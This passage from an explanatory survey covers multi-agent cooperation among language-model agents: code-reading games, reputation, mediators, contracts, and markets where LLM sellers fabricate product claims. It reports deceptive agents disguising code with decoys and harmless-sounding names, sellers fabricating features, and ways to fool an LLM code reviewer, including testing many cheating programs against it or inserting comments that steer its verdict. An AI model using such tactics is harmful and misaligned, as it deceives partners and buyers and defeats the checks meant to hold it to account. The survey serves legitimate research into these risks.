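| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
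| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Removing the names reduced accuracy only slightly, so the models were mostly relying on the code's logic. Some of these strategies may have been in their training data, although obfuscation makes them harder to recognise.

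Models did worse on the 85 programs that make random choices. Some of their errors were unavoidable, because the code of such a program doesn't determine what it will do in a given run. For example, a program that defects at random in 5% of rounds has a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting.

A trading partner would also need to know more than this test measures. A program that cooperates for ten rounds and defects in the eleventh counts as cooperative. So does one that punishes a single defection forever, which is a problem for a partner that sometimes defects by mistake.

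### Agents told to cooperate, deceive or win

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had pairs of agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents ran Kimi K2, an open model from 2025. Each agent described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program. The two programs played ten rounds of a game, and then the agents wrote new programs, for ten generations in all.

An agent writing its fifth program could see its opponent's fourth program but not the opponent's fifth. The finished program received the opponent's current code when it ran. It could search that code with ordinary programming tools but couldn't ask a language model what the code meant, so its analysis of the current code was much cruder than the agent's analysis of the old code.

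Each agent received one of three instructions. Cooperative agents were told to maximise their score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving anyone, and to defend themselves if necessary. Payoff maximisers were told only to maximise their score. Deceptive agents were told to maximise their score and were allowed to mislead the opponent through the logic or presentation of their code.

One of the two games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid that holds a red coin and a blue coin. A player gains 1 point for taking either coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

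GPT-4o classified the programs by comparing each one with the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against that program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit its weaknesses and were the only ones that often wrote feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead.

In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent worked out that its opponent always followed a fixed rule to walk towards a coin. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step and pick the best reply. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, comments describing a "slightly improved greedy heuristic", and harmless-sounding names for the prediction functions.

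Little of this disguise reached the finished program, which has no decoy and no comments. The instructions for writing the code forbade comments, which may partly explain this. A careful reader can see that the program tries each move and calculates the opponent's reply. The program never reads the opponent's current code, so its predictions could be wrong if the opponent had changed its rule since the last generation.

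Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. All three kinds of agent scored best against cooperative agents, which lost a few points to the other two kinds. These results come from one model that wasn't very good at disguising its code, so a more skilful deceiver might succeed.

### Which agents survived

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution, to estimate which kind of agent would dominate over time. The population starts with equal shares of the three kinds. A kind's share grows if its average payoff against the current population is above the overall average, and shrinks if it is below. The payoffs come from matches between the agents, and the agents learn nothing new as the shares change.

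In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers replaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents, whatever the starting mix. The prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with cooperative agents and one with deceptive agents, so either population could keep out a few agents of the other type.

It isn't clear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first generation, when the agents had no earlier results to learn from, and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. The games lasted ten rounds, rather than the single round assumed in the theory, and over ten rounds tit for tat can sustain cooperation without reading any code.

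A smaller experiment came closer to the theory. Two DeepSeek-V3 agents separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, even if they weren't exact copies. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

This avoids the fragility of Tennenholtz's exact-match program. But the instructions suggested tests that are easy to fool, such as counting the words for cooperating and defecting in the opponent's code. Also, neither agent was trying to deceive.

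### Strategies in plain English

Glass argues that code is unnecessary once a language model has to interpret it. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is a short English document that everyone can read. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and decides alone whether to split them equally or keep them all.

Nine strategies, about 500 words in total, played every combination of roles, including games against copies of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as referee, read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required.

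| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Players that would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, unless they also share with cheats | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Players that would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Players that return cooperation | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Players that seem cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Players whose copies would share with each other | 55.6 |
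| Intelligence | Players whose decisions depend on the recipient | 52.9 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | No one | 40.4 |

Selfish kept all 60 units every time and still came last, because only Generous shared with it. An amount v is worth ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Since 60 units are worth 4.11 and 30 are worth 3.43, a dictator who shares loses 0.68 and the recipient gains 3.43. A strategy therefore gains overall even if it has to share with five players to get one more dictator to share with it. If value were proportional to the amount, the dictator would lose as much as the recipient gained, and this advantage would disappear.

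The strategies could cooperate because each dictator's decision could depend on the recipient's document, and because the referee interpreted vague rules generously. When Mirror meets its copy, each shares only if the other would, so both sharing and both taking satisfy the rule. FairBot's rule is circular in a similar way, but Löb's theorem implies that two copies of FairBot cooperate. For Mirror, the referee had to choose the outcome. In one published transcript, it concludes that two copies of Mirror would share because the strategy is cooperative in nature, like tit for tat. A less generous reading of the same words could have led both to take.

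Among other models, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the referee on 79 of the 81 pairs and Claude Fable 5 on 78. They differed from the referee only on borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too lenient towards cheats. A strategy loses five times as much when another player doesn't share with it as when it shares once by mistake, so an honest agent has good reason to state its terms clearly.

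Clear terms don't guarantee cooperation, even between strategies that share with ordinary cooperators and punish cheats. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards cheats. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous, so Chivalry and Cooperation coalition take from each other. By contrast, Oesterheld's four short programs can all cooperate with one another.

Glass also simulated how the proportions of the nine strategies would change if strategies with better scores attracted more players. From 2,000 random starting mixes, about 80% ended with equal proportions of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and almost no Generous players. The other 20% ended with a mix that included Chivalry and Generous. Nearly all players shared in both outcomes, so very little was at stake in the competition between the two strategies.

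A strategy in this game can't behave differently from what its document says, because the referee acts on the document itself. Glass acknowledges that misrepresented strategies would change how the game works. Anti-exploiter might be easy to deceive, since one of its tests is whether a document could be described as kind, cooperative or generous. A deceiver could surround one harsh rule with a page of kind sentiments, but none of the nine strategies is written this way.

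### Reading a program in order to beat it

Besides cooperating, a language model can use another player's code to work out the best response to it. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the model o4-mini this task. The model read a partner's program, wrote one in reply, and revised it after seeing any errors and the resulting scores. In one game, both players get 11 if they both choose the first option, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs settled on 11 each straight away.

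They were much less reliable in a grid world where two agents had to collect food together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average varied widely and fell in the later stages. Lin and colleagues chose tasks in which both players wanted the same result, so neither had a reason to mislead the other through its code.

Models with conflicting interests can also read each other's programs to gain an advantage. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had five models write programs to beat fixed opponents in four games. Each model won more often when it could read the opponent's source code than when it knew only the rules. Weaker models gained the most, because stronger ones often found a good strategy without the code.

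Hiding a program's code offers only partial protection. Rahmani and colleagues also asked twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to reconstruct programs by watching them play and testing them against specially designed opponents. The best model closed 72% of the gap between the actions of a simple starter program and those of the original, and the worst closed 34%. Even these imperfect copies helped the models win more often.

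Whether an honest agent should publish its program depends on the program and the game. FairBot loses nothing when opponents read it, because their best reply is to cooperate. A supplier would lose a lot by publishing a bargaining program that contains its lowest acceptable price. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of the prisoner's dilemma in which formal programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other.

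### What a 12% error rate costs

Suppose the manufacturer uses a model that misjudges 12% of cooperative programs and 12% of defecting ones, and the manufacturer cooperates only when the model judges a program cooperative. With the usual payoffs, a supplier that submits a cooperative program earns 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 on average. A supplier that submits a randomly chosen defecting program earns 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48 on average. If errors fell at random, the supplier would therefore earn more by cooperating.

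But a deceiver can write 20 different cheating programs, try each on the same model before the deal, and submit one that passes. If each has an independent 12% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.88^20, or about 92%. The deceiver then gets 5 and the manufacturer gets 0. SPARC doesn't measure this risk, because nobody wrote its programs to fool a language model. A deceiver could also use comments in the code to tell the model what to conclude, although a buyer can remove them first, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did.

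The models in SPARC date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. Deceivers can also use better models, both to write disguised code and to test it. The manufacturer could make deception harder by keeping secret which model reads the programs or by requiring several different models to agree. It could also accept only programs simple enough for a formal proof, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner left out of their experiments. It would still need evidence that the program it read is the one that runs.

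### When the agent has no short program

In all these experiments, a program or a document makes the final decision. An agent that negotiates directly through a language model has no such text to show. Lin and colleagues explain that its weights are a poor substitute because very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Even reordering a network's internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does.

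A partner could instead rely on indirect evidence, such as how similar the two agents seem. If two agents always make the same choice, each does better when both cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning by giving nine models a similarity score before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity but always cooperated at high scores, usually starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected regardless of the score.

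Some models cooperated even when the score was meaningless. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised it as noise, but sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%.

Models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. Their answers to a set of very hard exam questions often differed, and when their similarity score reflected this, they nearly always defected. When they instead read each other's answers and reasoning, they rated themselves much more alike and cooperated far more often. A deceiver could exploit this by imitating its partner's style of reasoning, or by reporting a high similarity score that the partner can't check.

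## Experiments comparing reputation, mediators and contracts

An agent can try to predict what a partner will do by reading the partner's program or reasoning. Firms can also change the game their agents play, so that even a selfish agent does better by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to do this: repeated play with the same partner, records of partners' past conduct, mediators that act for both sides, and contracts.

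The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash was tested both with and without reasoning before it answered. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and did not name the games. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, but each combination of models, game and mechanism was run only three times.

All four games were social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The public goods game works like Shi and colleagues' token game, except that each of the three players has a single point to put into the pool. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both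 receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2, so each has a reason to name a slightly lower number than the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

### How the four mechanisms work

In the repetition condition, the same players meet again and remember the last three rounds. They read in the prompt that each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another. In the reputation condition, players get a new random partner every round and see that partner's recent games. In a fuller version, they also see what the partner's earlier opponents had done in their own previous games, and so on further back.

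A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everybody can read. Suppose the mediator in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. If the supplier delegates, the manufacturer gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If the supplier doesn't delegate, the mediator defects on the manufacturer's behalf, as a selfish manufacturer would have done. So the manufacturer never does worse by delegating than by acting for itself.

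A contract adds payments between players that depend on their actions, and it takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2. A lone defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Whatever the other player does, cooperating therefore earns 2 and defecting earns 1.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random.

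### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation between purely selfish players. Whenever a combination of actions gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game does, each mechanism has a subgame perfect equilibrium with those higher payoffs. A subgame perfect equilibrium remains a Nash equilibrium after any course of events, so players would carry out their threats if someone cheated.

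Repetition and reputation can sustain cooperation in this version of the prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of another round is at least one half. The experiments used 80%, which was more than enough.

For reputation, the proof also needs the fuller histories. If agent A defects against B because B cheated somebody earlier, and A's next partner sees only that A defected, the partner can't tell whether A was punishing B or betraying it. The partner may then punish A, which gives agents a reason not to punish cheats. With the simpler records, the researchers could prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that no agent would carry out. The same weaker guarantee applies when players see a limited number of past rounds, as they did in the experiments.

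The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it, because every mechanism also has an equilibrium in which everyone always defects and rejects any contract.

### Contracts did best and reputation worst

The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
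|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simpler records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts and mediators worked well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

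Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, because contracts transferred points to it from other players. Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice under contracts. An agent can therefore sign a contract that benefits the group and still do poorly itself.

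The researchers also simulated selection among the six models over 1,000 steps, using the same kind of replicator dynamics as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, in which models with higher payoffs gain share. The average score rose to 0.99 under repetition and 1.00 under mediation and contracts, but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism. When a mechanism rewards cooperation, models that defect or act erratically receive lower payoffs and become rare, and the remaining models cooperate with each other. The simulation suggests that if firms kept switching to whichever agent had the highest payoff, they would end up with agents that cooperate under these rules.

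This calculation requires a table of how each model scores against every other. The researchers could not build one for reputation because partners change every round, so the experiment can't show whether reputation would also have improved under selection.

### Why good records earned so little

An agent has a selfish reason to earn a good record only if partners treat it better for having one. In *CoopEval*, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Part of this drop may reflect growing caution, because partners without records appeared only in the first round, before anyone had been cheated. The models also punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

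In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini chose selfish actions 50% to 100% of the time, and later partners could see these choices in their records. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few defectors may be enough to undermine cooperation among all the players. They also had GPT-5.2 classify the models' explanations of their decisions. In the games with reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions, and none mentioned returning a partner's good or bad behaviour.

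The fuller histories, which the theorem requires, lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting these histories from three rounds to two raised the score from 0.36 to 0.54. The models may have been bad at using long, nested records. With the simpler records, lowering the chance of another round from 90% to 70% raised the score in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.32 to 0.54. This is harder to explain, because a good reputation is worth less when fewer future rounds are expected.

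People may handle reputation better than AI agents do. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which human participants gave more when the benefit would come back from third parties than when it would come from the recipient.

### A study in which reputation worked

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), reached a much more favourable result with a system called RepuNet. They simulated 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short description of its partner, scored the partner from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay in contact. Agents could also gossip about partners to other agents, who judged how credible the gossip was.

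The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments that a partner could keep or divide as promised. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
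| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of it was positive, so agents could rarely have used it to spot a cheat. Reputation had a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma when the agents ran Qwen3 Plus or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Several design differences could explain the contrast with *CoopEval*. RepuNet agents could drop a partner they distrusted, and agents with bad reputations became isolated. *CoopEval* agents had to play whomever they met, so they could punish a cheat only by defecting, which left a defection on their own record. RepuNet agents also worked from short summaries they had written themselves instead of lists of past games. In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma, the prompts also described half of the agents as altruistic and cooperative, so good partners were available from the start.

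Cooperation fell to 9% when agents could form links but had neither reputation nor gossip, so these altruists and the links were not enough to sustain it. But Ren and colleagues did not test reputation without links, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from being able to leave a bad partner. Neither study set out to test agents that build a good reputation in order to betray it.

### Trusting the right partners and still failing to agree

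Agents that judge each other correctly may still not act on those judgments. In October 2026, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had groups of five agents negotiate over projects. Each project had five issues, such as budget and location, with four options per issue. A deal needed four of the five votes. Four of the agents had the goal of reaching a deal, though each had a private minimum it would accept. The fifth was a saboteur whose secret goal was to make every negotiation fail.

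The same five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, with up to 15 proposals for each. After each project, every agent updated a trust score for each of the others and carried only these scores into the next negotiation. The researchers compared three ways of scoring: a formula based on counts of good and bad behaviour, a fixed list of criteria, and criteria the agent chose itself. In the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth project.

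Sarker and colleagues, who concentrated on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, found that trust scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. In groups where one agent had instructions to bargain hard, Grok agents agreed on 45.5% of projects without trust scores, and on up to 68.5% when they had scores and the prompt explained how to use them. The same advice did little when every score stayed at 0.5, so the agents needed both informative scores and instructions for using them. With their best scoring method, Gemini agents judged the saboteur more accurately than Grok agents did, but their agreement rate rose less. In groups with two hard bargainers, trust scores did not significantly change how often agents agreed, with or without the advice.

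The researchers then gave Grok agents the advice along with scores that other Grok agents had formed without it. Agreement rose from 35.5–45% to 61.5–66%, depending on the scoring method. Most of the gain therefore came from agents using the scores better rather than forming better ones.

Every project had at least one deal that all four agents other than the saboteur could accept, but if the saboteur voted against it, all four had to vote for it to pass. In groups with two hard bargainers, about 90% of the failures among Gemini agents with trust scores included such a deal that was proposed but rejected by one hard bargainer and the saboteur. For Grok the figure was up to 48%. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases it recognised that its own vote was decisive.

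Some of these failures occurred because the instructions told hard bargainers to hold out for more than their minimum. The saboteur also differs from a crooked supplier, which wants the deal to go through. Still, a supplier's agent could prove its honesty to a buyer and lose the order because the buyer's agent can't use the proof.

### Who enforces the agreement

Contracts and mediators require less judgement of this kind, because they make a partner's character matter less. If an agent must pay 2 for defecting, a deceiver has the same reason to cooperate as an honest agent. When models cooperated in *CoopEval*, the reasons they gave most often were their own payoff and the best reply to what others would do, which is consistent with this. So, as with the bond, a record of kept contracts is weak evidence of how an agent would behave without them.

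The commitment has to bind both sides, since a selfish agent still gains by defecting against a partner that is bound to cooperate. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes its own action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if every agent commits. The researchers prove that mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents don't have to reveal their programs, but the simulated environment itself enforces their commitments.

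*CoopEval* also assumes perfect enforcement, with software that detects every action and transfers the points without error. As with the bond, a less reliable enforcer would need a larger penalty. If the enforcer detected only 40% of defections, the payment would have to exceed 2.5 instead of 1.

A mediator needs to control agents' actions as well as know about them. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a barter market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents, each of which made one good and needed two others. An agent could accept an offer, take the goods and deliver nothing. Of the eight arrangements they tested, mediation held up best as they added disruptive agents. They then gave hostile agents instructions for attacking the mediator and refined them through six versions. The most effective attack reduced the honest agents' gains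 by 13.3%, and trade never collapsed. But the mediator was part of the simulation and could exchange the goods itself. A mediator between two real firms could hold the manufacturer's payment until delivery, but it couldn't make the factory produce good parts.

Someone must also decide what the parties agreed to. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the right colour for each move. Each agent had plenty of one colour and often needed the other's chips. An agent could promise to spend its own chips on the other's later moves, but it could break that promise when the time came.

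The researchers therefore let the agents negotiate binding contracts first. In one version, a language model turned the agreement into a short list of squares and payments, which both agents had to approve and a program enforced. In another, the contract stayed in plain English, and before each move a language model reread the whole negotiation to decide whether the agreement covered that move. Contracts could improve on ordinary trading. The coded version leaves less room for dispute but works only for promises that the agents can state exactly. A plain-English contract can cover more, but both agents then depend on how the language model interprets it.

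Agents may also refuse to accept enforcement. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with public goods games in which reasoning models often avoided an institution that could punish free riders, while some models without reasoning joined it and cooperated. Enforcement also costs money, and comparisons of these mechanisms have mostly left out that cost, according to *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026).

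The manufacturer therefore needs evidence about the enforcer as well as the supplier. If the enforcer is a program, a hardware attestation could show both firms that it will follow the agreed rules. The program would still need information about whether the parts in a crate were good. An independent inspector could provide it, but if the firms don't pay for one, the manufacturer's complaint may be the only evidence available.

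## Simulated markets where sellers can lie

One manufacturer's complaint about one supplier is weak evidence. An online platform may receive thousands of complaints about many sellers, and can lower a seller's rating so that fewer buyers choose that seller. Researchers have recently built simulated markets in which language models write the listings and do the shopping, partly to find out how well a platform can keep sellers honest this way.

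### Akerlof's used cars

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can ruin a market. Some cars, which Americans call lemons, have faults that only their owners know about. Suppose half the cars are good and half are lemons.

| | Worth to its owner | Worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good car | 8 | 10 |
| Lemon | 2 | 4 |

Every car is worth 2 more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell good cars from lemons, so they pay at most the average value, 7. Owners of good cars value them at 8 and would rather keep them. Buyers then expect only lemons and pay 4, and the trade in good cars disappears. It would survive only if at least two thirds of the cars were good, because the average value to a buyer would then reach 8.

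With unforgeable certificates, owners of good cars could prove their quality and stay in the market.

### Agents that overrate themselves

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, June 2026) applies this reasoning to agents that hire other agents. Under current protocols for connecting agents, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, an agent publishes a list of its skills and how to call them. The list has no field for how often the agent succeeds.

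In Mittal's example, an agent reviewing a contract hires another to summarise the clauses that set out which party must cover the other's losses. The hired agent runs on a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but mixes up the parties, so it returns a tidy but wrong summary. It has not lied, because it reports what it takes to be true, but its advertisement looks the same as a reliable agent's.

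If callers can't distinguish reliable agents from unreliable ones, they trust both equally, so an owner who pays to make an agent more reliable gains nothing. Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which reliable agents are right 92% of the time and the others 55%. When callers believed advertisements, owners stopped investing and the reliability callers received fell to 55% within a few rounds. The simulation uses fixed numbers and no language models, so it doesn't show how bad real markets are.

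Errors also build up when agents pass work along a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right only 0.85³ of the time, or about 61%. Suppose a check after each step catches and corrects a share v of the errors. An agent with reliability r then has an effective reliability of

1 − (1 − r)(1 − v)

With r = 0.85 and v = 0.5, this is 0.925, and the chain of three is right about 79% of the time. Checks matter more in longer chains, but they can't make up for poor agents, as these figures for five agents show.

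| Each agent is right | Chain of five, no checks | Chain of five, half of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 5% | 28% |
| 92% of the time | 66% | 82% |

Agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors may not be independent. If they aren't, a second agent's opinion is weaker evidence than it seems. A caller can still add up the agents' error rates to get an upper limit on the chain's failure rate, since this doesn't require independence. For the three agents with checks, the limit is 3 × 0.075, or 22.5%.

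Mittal proposes that callers set tasks whose answers they already know, look for test results that others can reproduce, and keep records of past work. Reliable agents can then stand out if an unreliable agent loses more than it gains by faking competence. The proof assumes that owners know how reliable their agents are, which fits deceivers better than agents that overrate themselves. Penalties can't deter an agent from a mistake it doesn't know about, though they may lead its owner to test it. Tasks with known answers work against both kinds of agent, because an agent without the skill will fail whatever it believes about itself.

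### Sellers told to be honest

In a shop, the usual problem is a seller that knows its claim is unsupported. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) simulated markets using the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Language models acted as sellers and wrote the product listings. Each seller saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings. Adding a feature that the catalogue didn't support counted as fabrication.

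The sellers ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yang and colleagues told them to list only genuine features, but under competitive pressure the sellers still fabricated features in 63% to 80% of listings. The researchers tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning that false claims would bring complaints and penalties helped much, and only with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, whose fabrication rates fell to 48% and 43% in one version of the test.

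However, the sellers had conflicting instructions. One version of the competitive prompt said their only objective was to beat competitors. Another told them to "ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could reasonably take to include the instruction to be honest. The high rates therefore show that a one-sentence instruction to be honest doesn't reliably outweigh pressure to win, but they don't measure how often these models would lie without that pressure.

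### A penalty based on complaints

The platform in these markets never learns which features are real. It sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that the platform subtracts from a seller's rating after each round:

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

- D is the seller's complaint rate.
- τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints, about 0.075 in the experiments. The last part of the formula is zero if complaints stay below this level, and otherwise equals the excess.
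- r is the seller's current rating, from 0 to 1, which the seller sees as 0 to 5 stars.
- λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers. The same excess costs a seller with a perfect rating 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero.
- c sets the overall severity.

The model assumes that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie brings fewer complaints. Without λ, the best-rated sellers could lie with the least penalty.

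Suppose c is 1, and each round a rating recovers half the distance to 1 before the platform subtracts the penalty. An honest seller and a lying one both start at 0.9, or 4.5 stars.

| | Honest seller | Lying seller |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Excess over 0.075 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Penalty | 0 | (1 + 3.6 × 0.9) × 0.125 = 0.53 |
| New rating | 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.9 + 0.05 − 0.53 = 0.42 |

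The honest seller's rating rises to about 4.8 stars and the lying seller's drops to 2.1. Buyers prefer higher ratings, so the lying seller loses sales.

A flat penalty, P = cD, has no allowance. With c = 3, the honest seller would lose 0.15 every round because of other people's mistakes. Its rating would settle at 0.7, or 3.5 stars, where the recovery of 0.15 equals the loss. A smaller c would help the honest seller but also the liar, because the liar's penalty is always four times the honest seller's. In the experiments, honest sellers kept 91% of their sales under a flat penalty with c = 3, and all their sales under the new rule. With only the allowance removed from the new rule, they kept 89%.

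The platform has to choose τ without knowing who is honest. Yang and colleagues suggest basing it on the sellers with the fewest complaints and adding a margin. This works if plenty of sellers are close to honest, which is doubtful in a market where most listings contain fabrications. The platform also can't work out λ from complaints, because it doesn't know which buyers were misled but didn't complain. It has to assume a value or pay for audits.

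### Why the sellers stopped lying

The penalty protected buyers by steering them away from low-rated sellers, but on its own it barely changed what sellers wrote. The models kept fabricating as their sales fell. They changed their behaviour only when Yang and colleagues added a note to the seller's prompt after its rating fell. The note told the seller that a change it had made to its listing had lowered its rating and sales, and that it should reverse that change.

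When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, to 16% and 20%. It fell by 17 and 34 points for the two closed models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini. When the note appeared only in the round after a seller's rating dropped, sellers went back to fabricating once their ratings recovered. A neutral note of similar length, given at the same times, had almost no effect.

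Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers were acting in their own interest, because they lied freely when lying cost nothing. But besides inviting reflection, the note identified the cause of the loss and gave instructions for dealing with it, although it didn't mention honesty. A real platform can set a penalty but can't write in a seller's private instructions, so it would have to rely on the seller's owner to add such a note, or on a model able to connect the loss to its cause by itself. Either way, the seller behaves honestly while lying is expensive. Lying resumed after ratings recovered, as one would expect of a seller with no honest disposition.

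A deceiver might also try to stay just inside the allowance. When Yang and colleagues told the models to do this without revealing the exact limit, the models misjudged it. Between 47% and 77% of their added claims were false, and their ratings collapsed. A seller that judged the limit perfectly would escape all penalties but could mislead only about 2% of buyers. Newer models may judge the limit more accurately.

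The allowance stops protecting buyers if misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. A bond fails for the same reason when its referee can't tell liars from honest sellers.

### Planning to cheat at the end

Ratings deter sellers from lying because a bad rating can reduce future sales, so they should have little effect when a seller is about to leave. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues looked for this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (May 2026), using a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o. The sellers knew that each of the five runs would last ten rounds. The platform fixed the prices.

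| What the seller does | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | 8 − 4 = 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | 3 − 2 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
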